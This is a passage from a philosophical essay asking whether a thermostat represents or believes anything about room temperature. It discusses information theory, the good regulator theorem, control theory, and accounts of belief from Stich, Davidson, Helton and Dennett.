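For simple states like a thermostat's reading or a rabbit's alarm, a weaker condition is more plausible: something of the same kind must have predicted x well enough, often enough, to be worth using. Makers use metal strips in thermostats because such strips have tracked the temperature, and rabbits have alarms because their ancestors' alarms sometimes occurred when foxes were near. How good those predictions had to be depends on how harmful each of the two kinds of error is, which mutual information does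 not take into account.

The definition works best as a test of how good a representation is. Something other than prediction, such as a function or a task, first settles that the switch is supposed to represent the coldness of the room, and in which houses. The technician's 0.86 bits then measure how well it does so. This agrees with Armstrong's advice to choose X and x on other grounds before comparing them. Using the definition this way also removes the need for a threshold. Aizawa had demanded one from Lloyd, arguing that reliability comes in degrees but representation typically does not.

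On this interpretation, Searle is partly right, because an ordinary thermostat gets its function from people, and what it represents therefore depends on their purposes. Ryder explains why this cannot be true of every representation. If a thermometer's reading has content only because of its user's thoughts, and those thoughts have content only because someone interprets them, the explanation never ends. Dretske and Millikan stopped the regress by appealing to functions that come from learning or natural selection, which a rabbit's alarm has and a thermostat's switch does not.

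## Whether a controller must represent what it controls

The theories of representation discussed so far treat a thermostat mainly as a detector. But a thermostat also keeps the room near a chosen temperature, and some writers argue that nothing can do this well without a model of what it controls. If they are right, the thermostat's success is evidence that it represents something.

### The good regulator theorem

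The best-known argument of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a system whose state S varies, a regulator that produces an action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. They called regulation successful when the entropy of Z, a measure of how much the outcome varies, is as low as possible.

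Suppose the regulator is a unit that can heat a house, cool it or do nothing, and S is the weather. The table shows the resulting state of the house.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | OK | Too cold | Too cold |
| Mild | Too hot | OK | Too cold |
| Hot | Too hot | Too hot | OK |

Hot, mild and cold weather are equally common. The unit cools the house in hot weather, does nothing in mild weather, and in cold weather either heats the house or does nothing, with equal probability. The house is then too cold one time in six and OK the rest of the time, so Z has an entropy of 0.65 bits.

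Conant and Ashby proved that an optimal regulator never lets the same state lead to different outcomes. A regulator that did could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always producing whichever one is more common overall. Here it should always heat the house in cold weather, which reduces the entropy to zero.

An optimal regulator might choose at random between actions that have the same outcome, such as using a gas heater or an electric one. Conant and Ashby called such regulators unnecessarily complex. The simplest optimal regulators always respond to the same state S with the same action R, so R = h(S) for some mapping h. By a model, they meant this mapping. They concluded that anyone who wants a good regulator has to make a model, and that a brain that regulates well must model its environment.

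Critics reply that a mapping from states to actions is much less than a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so it never has to infer the state from partial evidence. A regulator that just copied the state to its output would count as a model. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024) observes that a regulator that always did the same thing would also count, if that were the best policy. The same piece repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350 °F (177 °C). By the theorem's standard, this thermostat regulates well because its outcomes have very low entropy.

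The theorem also concerns the wrong direction of prediction. If R is a function of S, someone who knows the weather can predict what the unit does, but Armstrong's definition requires predicting the weather from what the unit does. Since H(R|S) is zero, the mutual information between R and S is H(R), which measures how varied the unit's actions are. It is 1.58 bits in the example, but it would be zero in a deep cellar, where the best policy might be to do nothing all year.

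An ordinary thermostat fits the theorem poorly. Conant and Ashby distinguished regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance from those that respond only to the resulting error. A cow in an icy wind responds to the cause, because it starts producing more heat when its skin senses the cold, before its blood has cooled. A thermostat responds only to the error, because it starts the furnace after the room has cooled. Conant and Ashby thought their theorem covered error-driven control too, but they called it primitive because it always leaves some variation in the outcome. A thermostat also has a dead band, so its action depends on which threshold the temperature reached last as well as on the current temperature. Its action is therefore a function of S only if S includes both.

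### From success to grounded symbols

In 2021 Armstrong used the theorem to connect success with well-grounded symbols. He acknowledged its mathematical caveats but extended it informally to the claim that every decent regulator must include a model of its system. He then used it to explain the ranking of his greenhouse detectors, in which the superintelligent robot does best because it has to model the many ways an intruder might try to fool it, while the door alarm models only its own circuit.

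This is plausible for detectors, but the theorem adds little to it. A detector succeeds when its verdict agrees with the facts, so a successful detector's verdict predicts the facts by definition. For other tasks, the inference from success to prediction can fail. For example, a greenhouse with steel walls and no door would keep intruders out without detecting anybody.

A theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd allows for such cases. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) illustrates it with earplugs, which reduce noise without registering it, and noise-cancelling headphones, which have to listen to the noise in order to cancel it. If S is the initial state of the surroundings and A is the controller's action, the theorem says that

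ΔH ≤ ΔH(blind) + I(S;A)

where ΔH is the reduction in entropy that the controller achieves, and ΔH(blind) is the largest reduction that any controller could achieve without information about S.

Suppose a room is equally likely to start too cold, OK or too hot. Heating moves it up one level unless it is already too hot, and cooling moves it down one level unless it is already too cold. A controller that always brings the room to OK removes 1.58 bits of entropy. A blind controller can remove at most 1 bit, whatever the starting probabilities, for example by always heating a room that is equally likely to be OK or too hot. So the successful controller's actions must carry at least 0.58 bits of information about how the room started. This supports Armstrong's conclusion better than the 1970 theorem does, although the information is about the room before the controller acts, not after.

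Wentworth also identified conditions under which an optimal regulator must store something that deserves to be called a model. It receives information now but has to act later, it must store as little as possible, and it learns only later which of many varied tasks it must do. For example, a caretaker who inspects a house in the morning, and might be asked in the afternoon to heat the nursery, air the kitchen or protect the pipes, has to remember whatever could matter for any of these jobs. The smallest sufficient memory is then equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the state of the house. A thermostat has one task and acts at once, so it doesn't need to store so much.

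### Control without a model

Richard Kennaway argued the opposite in *Without models*, the post that began the 2009 LessWrong debate about whether control systems contain models. A car's cruise control, for example, can multiply the gap between the desired and actual speeds by a constant and adjust the throttle by the result. This holds the speed steady without sensing hills or headwinds or predicting anything.

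Kennaway used "model" to mean signals designed to relate to each other as the corresponding properties of the outside world do. The thermostat's designer has such a model and knows, for instance, that running the furnace warms the room. The thermostat has only a rule for turning the heat on below one temperature and off above another, and that rule does not correspond to anything outside the thermostat.

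One commenter objected that a thermometer already fits Kennaway's definition of a model, with a single signal, because its reading corresponds to the temperature. Another compared this single-signal model to a straight line, which mathematicians count as a degenerate conic section. A programmer thought that a stored temperature becomes a model as soon as something else depends on it. Kennaway accepted that one could call the curve of a metal strip a "trivial model with one variable". But a thermometer has the same trivial model and controls nothing, so the model cannot explain the thermostat's control.

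That reply is right about how control works, but it does not refute the commenters' point. Representing the temperature requires only a state that follows it, not a model of how heating changes it. Kennaway himself thinks control depends on such a state. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway 2015) argues that control is impossible without sensing the controlled variable, and that control can be no more accurate than the sensing. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which opposes claims of machine consciousness, also accepts that a thermostat contains a model of the room's temperature in Conant and Ashby's sense, but denies that this makes it conscious.

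According to the internal model principle, an engineering result summarized in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), a controller can regulate perfectly against a whole class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. For example, to cancel a steady loss of heat completely, a controller needs a part that can hold a steady value. The principle does not apply to an on-off thermostat, which regulates imperfectly by letting the temperature drift between two thresholds.

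Control also bears on which temperature the strip represents. Suppose the heating comes on at 20 °C and goes off at 21 °C, and a candle keeps the thermostat 5 °C warmer than the rest of the room. The thermostat will stay between 20 and 21 °C while the room settles between 15 and 16 °C. Kennaway describes the Test for the Controlled Variable, in which an experimenter disturbs a variable and checks whether something opposes the change. By this test, the thermostat controls the temperature of its own strip, and controls the room's only when the two agree. So control, like correlation, supports the view that the strip represents its own temperature, and anyone who thinks it represents the room's still has to appeal to the thermostat's function.

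### Good control leaves little to predict

A good thermostat is a problem for the predictive definition. It keeps the room nearly always the same, which makes H(x) small, and mutual information cannot exceed H(x).

Let x be which of McCarthy's three conditions the room is in. Suppose the room is OK 99% of the time, too cold 0.5% of the time and too hot 0.5% of the time. Then

H(x) = 0.99 log₂(1/0.99) + 2 × 0.005 log₂(1/0.005) = 0.014 + 0.076 ≈ 0.09 bits

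No internal state can carry more information than this about which condition holds. If all three conditions were equally likely, the limit would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

An imperfect sensor provides less information. Suppose the thermostat's state is right 98% of the time in each condition of the room, and its errors are split equally between the two wrong states. It provides 1.42 bits if the three conditions are equally common, but only 0.06 bits in the well-controlled room, where about two in three of its "too cold" states are false alarms.

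So the better a thermostat works, the worse its state is as a symbol for x. Armstrong's other measure, conditional entropy, fails in the opposite way, because even a jammed switch scores well here, as it did in the very cold house.

Ashby had concluded by 1956 that a regulator's function is to block the flow of information. *Cybernetics Regulation in Biological Systems Selection 7* (2019) reproduces the passage, in which he imagined testing two water baths for a day against similar disturbances and then comparing their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record gives no information about the heat and cold that reached it.

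In one of Kennaway's simulations, a controller held a variable near zero against a randomly changing disturbance by adjusting its output in proportion to the accumulated error. The output's correlation with the controlled variable was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero, although each directly affects the other. Its correlation with the disturbance was −0.999, although the controller did not sense the disturbance. If the variables are normally distributed, the output carries practically no information about the controlled variable and about 4.5 bits about the disturbance.

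Heating a house has a similar effect. Suppose a furnace that ran all the time would keep a house 40 °C warmer than the air outside. To hold the house at 20 °C, it has to run half the time when it is 0 °C outside and a quarter of the time when it is 10 °C. Someone who timed the furnace could estimate the outdoor temperature quite well, while the indoor temperature would barely change from day to day. Few people would conclude that the thermostat represents the weather and not the room. Nothing in the thermostat records or uses the furnace's running time.

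Describing the room's temperature more finely only postpones the difficulty. If the temperature spends equal time in each tenth of a degree between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, a perfect sensor can provide log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about which tenth it is in. If the thermostat held the room within half that range, the sensor could provide only 2.3 bits. Each further halving removes another bit, until the remaining variation is too small for the sensor to register.

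The same thing happens to people. A careful driver almost never leaves her lane, so her impression that the car is in its lane carries very little information about whether it is. Nobody would infer from this that she doesn't know where the car is.

### Disconnecting the heating

The natural fix is to widen the set of environments, E, to include ones in which someone has disconnected the heating or sets the room's temperature from outside. The room is then too cold or too hot much more often, so an observer can check whether the thermostat's state follows the temperature.

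These situations are worth including even if they are rare, because what the thermostat would do in a cold room helps explain why the room is hardly ever cold. The thermostat keeps the room warm because its switch would close if the room became colder.

Including them does not determine how much weight they should have. The next table shows the most that any internal state could provide, assuming the three conditions are equally common whenever someone sets the temperature from outside.

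| Share of time that someone sets the temperature | Limit on mutual information, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 1.26 |
| 100% | 1.58 |

One can avoid this choice by using Shannon's *capacity*, the largest mutual information a channel could provide under any distribution of inputs. For the sensor that is right 98% of the time, the capacity is 1.42 bits, whether or not the furnace is working. Capacity measures how well the sensor can distinguish the three conditions, which seems closer to what people mean when they say that a thermostat represents the temperature than how much an observer learns from the sensor on a typical day. One still has to decide whether the sensor is in the sun and how it is wired.

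The test also requires care. Kennaway warns that an experimenter who tries to set a controlled variable must either overpower the controller, which puts it in an abnormal state, or watch it cancel the change. Disconnecting the furnace avoids both problems. The disconnected thermostat is McCarthy's example of a thermostat with its wires cut, which he wanted to say still knows whether the room is too cold. He was right by the repaired definition, and cutting the wires makes the strip's information easier to measure.

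The repair complicates the earlier suggestion that a state gets its content from ordinary environments. A thermostat's ordinary environments are mostly rooms it is already keeping warm, where its state predicts very little. So ordinary conditions would have to include the sensor's surroundings, such as a shaded wall, but exclude the thermostat's own effect on the room.

### Beliefs for every good regulator

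A newer theorem replaces Conant and Ashby's mapping with something more like belief. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses.

In the model, time passes in steps and nothing happens by chance. At each step, the agent's state determines its action. The action and the environment's state determine the environment's next state and a signal to the agent's sensors. The signal and the agent's current state then determine the agent's next state.

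The observer next chooses a *good set*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. In Virgo and colleagues' example, a thermostat succeeds if the room stays between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a *regulating set*, which is a nonempty set of combinations that lead only to combinations in the same set. Once the agent and its environment are in the regulating set, regulation never fails.

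The observer can now read beliefs off the regulating set, called K here. If m is a state of the agent and y a state of the environment, the belief in state m is

ψ(m) = {y : (m, y) is in K}

When the agent is in state m, it believes that the environment is in one of the states that K pairs with m. These beliefs only divide possible states from impossible ones, without assigning probabilities.

For a controller's states to count as beliefs, they must also change sensibly. Suppose a person believes that the environment is in one of several states, then takes an action and receives a signal. They can work out where each possible state would have led and rule out those that would have produced a different signal. Their new belief must include every state the environment could now be in. It may include more, because Virgo and colleagues allow the person to forget.

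The central step of the proof is that the beliefs defined by K change in this way if and only if a system that starts in K stays in K. Since K also lies within the good set, the agent always believes that its goal is satisfied, and always acts in a way that it believes will keep the goal satisfied. The proof is short because the beliefs are only a restatement of the regulating set.

### What the thermostat would believe

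A simplified version of McCarthy's thermostat shows how much content these beliefs have. The room warms by 1 °C per step while the switch is closed and cools by 1 °C per step while it is open. The switch closes when the sensor detects 19 °C or below, opens at 21 °C or above, and stays as it is in between. The good set is every combination of room and thermostat states in which the room is between 19 and 21 °C. The room then cycles between those two temperatures.

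| Switch | Room | Next room temperature | Next switch position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 19 °C | 20 °C | Closed |
| Closed | 20 °C | 21 °C | Open |
| Open | 21 °C | 20 °C | Open |
| Open | 20 °C | 19 °C | Closed |

These four combinations form the regulating set. The thermostat believes that the room is at 19 or 20 °C when its switch is closed, and at 20 or 21 °C when its switch is open. These beliefs update correctly, but less precisely than they could. Someone who believed that the room was at 19 or 20 °C, turned on the heat and then learned that it was at 21 °C or above could conclude that it was at exactly 21 °C. In the same situation, the thermostat's switch opens and it believes only that the room is at 20 or 21 °C.

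Each belief rules out one of the three temperatures. Over the cycle, the temperature has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Knowing the switch's position reduces this to 1 bit, so the switch provides half a bit of information about the temperature.

An observer with lower standards would ascribe vaguer beliefs to the same thermostat. If any temperature from 15 to 25 °C is good enough, the largest regulating set pairs the closed switch with every temperature from 15 to 24 °C, and the open switch with every temperature from 16 to 25 °C. Each belief excludes only one of the eleven whole-degree temperatures. The observer could still choose the smaller regulating set, and so ascribe the sharper beliefs, because the theorem allows either choice.

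Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these beliefs are trivial. A doorstop achieves its goal by existing. It has only one state, so its belief never changes, however complicated the world it is supposed to be about. At the other extreme, a detective's state changes as she interviews witnesses and eliminates suspects, and those changes reflect real knowledge of the case. A thermostat's belief does change, but a thermostat is still much closer to the doorstop than to the detective.

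Many of the thermostat's "beliefs" would be just the conditions for its success, exactly like the doorstop's. Suppose the description of the environment includes whether the furnace has fuel. Without fuel the room eventually becomes too cold, so the regulating set contains only combinations in which the furnace has enough. The thermostat would therefore believe that the furnace has fuel, whatever state the thermostat is in. By the same reasoning, it would believe that its wires are intact and that nobody has left a window open in a snowstorm.

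### The observer and McCarthy's ascriber

Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer imposes the model from outside. The observer decides which part of the world is the agent, what its goal is and which regulating set explains its success. A different observer might ascribe different beliefs to the same system. They compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals to understand its behaviour.

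McCarthy's ascriber has much the same role. Virgo and colleagues turn one of his criteria, that a machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals, into a condition that someone can prove or refute for a given machine. They also add a rule for how beliefs must change, whereas McCarthy asked only that they change reasonably.

But McCarthy wanted the ascription to be economical and useful, and the theorem requires neither. He ascribed three possible beliefs to his thermostat, none of them about whether the heat was on or whether there was fuel. Under the theorem, the thermostat has a belief about every feature of the environment on which its success depends, and the doorstop has beliefs too. Virgo and colleagues suggest that a simpler interpretation may be more practical, and that one might measure whether some interpretations are better than others, but they do not supply the measure.

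The two approaches also differ about error. The theorem's construction uses the agent's actual environment as its model, and as long as the pair stays in the regulating set, the environment's true state is always among those the agent considers possible, so the agent's beliefs are never false. McCarthy needed false beliefs because he wanted to use them to find faults. Virgo and colleagues can allow for false beliefs by letting the agent's model differ from its real surroundings. An observer who brings a candle near the thermostat but still interprets the thermostat as if there were no candle can say that it falsely believes the room is at 20 or 21 °C. The theorem doesn't specify when the observer should switch to a model that includes the candle.

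Searle wanted a difference between minds and other things that does not depend on the observer, and the theorem does not provide one. If an observer counts every possible state as good, then every system is a good regulator. Even a hurricane would qualify, though it would believe only that the world is in some state. An observer who wants to ascribe a more definite belief has less freedom. Virgo and colleagues argue that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. In the simplified house, for example, nobody can consistently interpret the closed switch as a belief that the room is at exactly 19 °C, because the switch is still closed one step later, when the room is at 20 °C.

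## What belief requires beyond representation

Even if a thermostat's closed switch represents that the room is too cold, it might not be a belief. Dretske thought that the magnets in marine bacteria were representations but not beliefs. Philosophers have variously proposed that, to be a belief, a representation must combine with other beliefs, contain concepts, respond to evidence or guide many kinds of action. Some of these proposals exclude the thermostat more clearly than others.

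### Combining with other beliefs

A person's brain contains many states that carry information and help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) calls them *subdoxastic*, meaning below the level of belief. One of its examples comes from the vision researcher Béla Julesz, who showed each eye a random pattern of black and white dots. People saw no depth when the two patterns were identical, but when Julesz shifted a patch of dots sideways in one pattern, the patch seemed to lie in front of the rest or behind it. The visual system must have registered the shift, but the viewers could say only that some dots looked nearer than others.

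Stich gave two reasons for denying that the state registering the shift is a belief. People cannot report it or become aware of it, and it leads to beliefs about depth but to little else. Beliefs, by contrast, are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can lead to almost any other, given suitable other beliefs. A viewer who reads in the laboratory notes that the dots have shifted, and who believes that a shift means the projector is faulty, will conclude that it is faulty. The state in her visual system could never have led her to that conclusion.

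A thermostat's closed switch is even more isolated. It starts the furnace, but the thermostat has no other states it could combine with to produce a new conclusion. A person who believes the room is too cold might conclude that someone has left a window open, that the baby needs a blanket or that the fuel has run out. By this standard, the switch's position is not a belief. It is not subdoxastic either, because the thermostat has no beliefs for it to help produce.

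Gilbert Harman counted many more states as beliefs. He thought that the visual system infers distances from cues such as overlapping surfaces, and that inference starts from beliefs, so he concluded that a perceiver has beliefs even about the stimulation of the retina. Stich agreed that perception may involve inference, but he concluded that inference can start from states that are not beliefs. He denied that the dispute was only about words. If the states that people can report and freely combine work differently from the others, psychologists who adopted Harman's usage would need a new word for the same distinction. Harman's argument doesn't show that a thermostat has beliefs, because nothing in a thermostat resembles an inference.

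Another objection is that people's beliefs are less well connected than this account suggests. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states people put into words and the states behind their unreflective behaviour both meet such standards imperfectly. Smithies, in the later *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, imagines someone who is ready to judge that a rule of grammar holds and believes that, if it does, the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken, but is not disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. One could reasonably say that this person believes the rule and reasons badly. Such cases make it hard to say how much inference belief requires, but the thermostat makes no inferences.

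### Concepts and mistakes

Beliefs can combine partly because they share components. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich notes that his concept of water occurs in his beliefs that water is H₂O and that Lake Michigan is mostly water, and in his desire for a glass of water. The thermostat's state has no components that could recur elsewhere, which is why McCarthy denied that the thermostat needs the concept "too cold".

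Davidson (1995), in *The Problem of Objectivity*, thought that having a concept takes more than being able to tell things apart. An earthworm that eats poison has only responded to a stimulus and has not mistaken the poison for food, though an observer may say that something has gone wrong. To have the concept of food, a creature must be able to judge that something is food and must understand that such a judgement could be mistaken.

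Davidson argued for this from the nature of belief. To believe something is to hold it true, which requires knowing what it would be for it to be true, and that its truth does not depend on what anyone believes. A believer therefore knows that its beliefs may be false. It also needs many other beliefs. Someone who wonders whether she is seeing a black snake must have beliefs such as that snakes are animals, have no feet and are smaller than mountains, although there is no fixed list of beliefs she must have.

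Davidson imagined a machine that seeks out sunny places, puts things out to dry and puts on sunglasses. He would not say it thinks the sun is shining unless it also showed that it understood what the sun is and what shining is. He mentioned the thermostat as another device that few people would seriously say has thoughts. When a candle makes a thermostat open its switch in a cold room, the thermostat is wrong only from an observer's point of view.

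Davidson also held that a creature can get the idea of a mistake only by communicating with others. *Donald Davidson*, a set of teaching notes, illustrates this with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. If one monkey responds to a lion in poor light as it would to a gazelle, the other has an example of a wrong response.

Roskies objects in *Davidson's Master Argument* that belief does not depend on language, however one interprets the requirement that a believer have a concept of belief. On a demanding interpretation, a believer must be able to attribute false beliefs to others, which many psychologists think children cannot do until about age four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they think so. On an undemanding interpretation, a believer needs only to grasp that the world can differ from how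 it takes the world to be. Davidson regarded surprise as a sign of this, and infants seem to show surprise long before they can talk. In one experiment, five-month-olds saw a researcher put a toy behind a screen and then add another. They looked longer when the lowered screen revealed one toy than when it revealed two.

This evidence counts against the link with language, but not against the idea that a believer must be able to find itself mistaken. An ordinary thermostat cannot do so even on the undemanding interpretation, because it makes no predictions. A slightly better one might. Suppose it predicts that the room will be 2 °C warmer after an hour of heating, measures no change and displays a fault message. It has registered a mismatch between prediction and measurement. If longer looking is enough to show that an infant has the idea of a mistake, it is unclear why the fault message isn't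 enough to show that the thermostat has it too. Davidson could answer that registering a mismatch is not the same as understanding that one was wrong. That is plausible, but it makes his requirement hard to test in anyone who cannot talk.

### Revising a belief on evidence

People usually stop believing there is coffee when they see that the pot is empty. Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, argues that a state someone cannot revise in this way is not a belief. She reasons that rationality requires people to revise a belief when they have strong enough evidence against it, but never requires a revision for which they lack the psychological mechanisms and skills. She concludes that believers are always able to revise their beliefs on such evidence, although they may be very reluctant to.

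Helton tests this conclusion on an imaginary woman called Sheryl, who has good evidence that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then makes her unable to give up this view, but leaves the rest of her mind intact. She reads notices and hears from friends that the market has moved to Sundays, but she still goes there to shop every Friday. Most people would probably say that Sheryl believes the market is on Fridays. Helton replies that sincerely endorsing a claim, acting on it and reasoning from it are not enough for belief, because someone can do all three with a fantasy. Her example is a girl in a novel who insists that her uncle is a vampire, to cope with his abuse. But the girl also seems to know the truth about her uncle, and nothing suggests that Sheryl knows the truth about the market, so the comparison does little to weaken the impression that Sheryl has a belief.

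In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, Flores defends a similar requirement but rejects this argument for it, because some believers, such as animals, are not subject to obligations. According to Flores, we use the concept of belief partly to pick out attitudes that people can change by offering evidence. A believer therefore needs a capacity to respond to evidence, though other factors may prevent it from working. Even people with clinical delusions seem to have this capacity, since many of them work to avoid evidence against their delusions and some give up their delusions during cognitive behavioural therapy.

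Flores also contrasts bees, which plausibly meet the requirement, with caterpillars, which do not. Bees seem to have mental maps of their surroundings, which they update when another bee's dance indicates where to find pollen. Caterpillars find food by climbing trees towards the light. When more light enters one eye, the legs on that side move more slowly, so the caterpillar turns towards the light, and no new information can change this. If someone puts a lamp at the foot of the tree, the caterpillars climb down and starve.

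Like the caterpillar, which can use only light, a thermostat with a candle beneath it can use only temperature to correct its response. A guard who hears a warning, by contrast, can look again at a suspicious table. The thermostat's state does change as the room warms, but the caterpillar's direction also changes with the light, so such a change isn't enough to show that the thermostat has given up a belief that the room is too cold.

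The thermostat passes Helton's version of the test. She requires only that a believer be able to revise a state when it *has* strong evidence against that state, and she lets a state pass trivially if such evidence is impossible. A thermostat's only evidence is the temperature of its strip, which never conflicts with its state. Helton would therefore need another condition to exclude the thermostat, and her view allows one because she presents the ability to revise as necessary for belief, not sufficient.

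### Guiding varied action

Gareth Evans, whose work Wright (1986) discusses, held that a belief is available for many different projects. He considered a rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food. The rat can show its supposed belief only by not eating the food. A person who believes that the food is poisonous might throw it away, warn a friend or serve it to an enemy, depending on what else the person believes and wants.

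Someone who is temporarily paralysed can still believe that the room is cold. Belief depends on what it would lead a person to do, given other aims and the ability to pursue them, rather than on whether she actually acts in many ways. But guiding action is not sufficient for belief. Helton points out that someone pretending to be an elephant may wave an arm like a trunk without believing that she is an elephant.

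A person who believes that the room is too cold may turn up the heating, put on a jumper or, if he wants to save money, do nothing. When the room is cold, the thermostat can only start the furnace. We distinguish beliefs from desires partly by how the same belief leads to different actions when desires change, so it is hard to say whether the thermostat's closed switch is more like a belief that the room is cold or a desire for heat.

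The dial provides a small exception. When the room is at 18 °C, the furnace should run if the dial is at 20 °C but not if it is at 16 °C, so the same indication of temperature has different effects at different settings. McCarthy's alternative scheme, which ascribes separate beliefs about what the temperature is and what it should be, fits this well. But every setting specifies a temperature for the room, so the indication still serves only one purpose, which is to control the room's temperature.

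In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards, meant to be measurable, for when an internal state of a large language model, a program trained to produce text, should count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The state should generally be right about matters the model can be expected to know. It should treat related claims consistently, such as by not marking both a claim and its negation as true. The same kind of state should mark truth in different subjects, such as geography and arithmetic, and the model should use it in producing its answers. An ordinary thermostat in a suitable room does well on accuracy. It also does well on use, since bending its strip by hand can start the furnace. Coherence and uniformity are too easy for it to meet, because it has very few states and only one subject.

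### Dennett's intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) started from how people predict behaviour. Someone could predict when an alarm clock will ring by studying its parts and applying the laws of physics, a strategy Dennett called the physical stance. It is easier to take what he called the design stance, and assume that the clock works as its makers intended and will ring at the time on its dial. The *intentional stance* treats a thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the thing ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

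On Dennett's view, a believer is any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously". The system believes a particular proposition if the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief. Dennett applied the stance to people, clams, chess computers and thermostats. Under the stance, a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough.

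Although the view seems to count everything as a believer, Dennett excluded the lectern in his lecture room because attributing beliefs to it adds no predictive power. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. But everyone already knew that it would stay put, and the speaker chose the belief and desire to fit.

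Dennett at first allowed the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, for instance that the room is too cold, that the boiler is off and that turning on the boiler would make the room warmer. He then objected that it has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so he replaced the words in its beliefs with letters. The thermostat can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that it should do K if it wants the A to be more F. The same control mechanism could regulate the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other devices, so the mechanism alone doesn't determine whether A is a room or a tank.

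Dennett next imagined improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear to be told how cold the room is, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also gets more tasks, such as choosing the fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping. These additions require a more complicated internal structure, in which each state can follow from many others and serve as a premise for further reasoning.

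These connections also narrow what the states could be about. A mechanism that recognizes shivering people and orders heating fuel would be of little use for controlling a train. As the connections multiply, fewer interpretations of the letters fit everything the device does, until only one remains in practice, though others are always possible in principle. At that point, Dennett was willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room. He noted that McCarthy made the same point by comparison with ciphers, since a longer coded text is less likely to have two unrelated solutions.

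Even people's connections with the world leave other interpretations open. Dennett used Hilary Putnam's example of Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except for a difference its inhabitants cannot detect, such as the chemical composition of what they call water. If someone swapped you with your double there, you would never notice. Your beliefs are about the boiler in your cellar, and not its twin, because you are actually connected to it. Similarly, a simple thermostat's state is about a particular boiler because someone attached it to that boiler.

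Dennett concluded that there is "no magic moment" between a simple thermostat and a system that really represents the world around it. Fancier thermostats have more demanding representations, household robots have still more demanding ones, and eventually we reach people. He thought these differences were of degree, but so large that understanding a thermostat helps very little in understanding how a person works inside.

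The lack of a sharp line between having and lacking beliefs does not make the thermostat a believer, just as the lack of an exact moment when a child becomes an adult does not make a newborn an adult. The improvements also give the device much of what other philosophers require for belief, including states that can serve as premises and several sources of evidence about the same thing. Someone could therefore accept this account of how a device might gradually acquire beliefs but deny that the original thermostat has any.

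### The engineer and the Martians

An engineer can predict what a thermostat will do without mentioning beliefs. Dennett's view therefore seems to face the same problem as McCarthy's, that a thermostat would have beliefs for some observers but not for others. Robert Nozick raised a similar objection about people. Suppose Martians could predict everything we do by calculating the movements of our particles. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as engineers don't need it to predict thermostats, so from their point of view we would not be believers.

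Dennett replied that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. In his example, a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, and Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order with many other movements, or another broker could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. Martians who saw only the particles would miss what all these possible orders have in common.

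The stance is most clearly useful when it replaces a long calculation. In another of Dennett's examples, a man phones his wife to say he is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks him to buy wine on the way. An eavesdropper can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian has to calculate a huge number of physical interactions to predict the same thing, including those that slow the car in time to avoid a collision.

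This reply works well for people but less well for thermostats. The alternative to calling a thermostat a believer is a design-stance description of when it turns the heat on and off, rather than particle physics, and that description also captures what different thermostats have in common. Adding that the thermostat believes the room is too cold doesn't help us predict anything more. People who know how a thermostat responds to temperature have no need to treat it as a believer, by Dennett's own reason for excluding the lectern. At best, the thermostat barely meets his requirement of voluminous prediction.

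### The web of connotations

McCarthy and Searle could perhaps have avoided their dispute by saying that thermostats have "simple beliefs" and people have "human-like beliefs". Armstrong considered this solution in 2018, but he thought the dispute also involved an unstated question. He thought McCarthy and Searle had extended the ordinary concept of belief to machines in different ways.

In McCarthy's narrow extension, as Armstrong described it, a belief is something inside an agent that varies with the truth of a proposition about the outside world. Searle's extension was broad because he wanted to keep the many properties that go with human beliefs, including the possibility of being nervous or superstitious. Armstrong called such a collection of properties a *web of connotations*. Other concepts have such webs too. For example, a car is a vehicle, generally burns fuel and generally travels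 at less than 150 kilometres an hour, even if nobody includes these facts in a definition.

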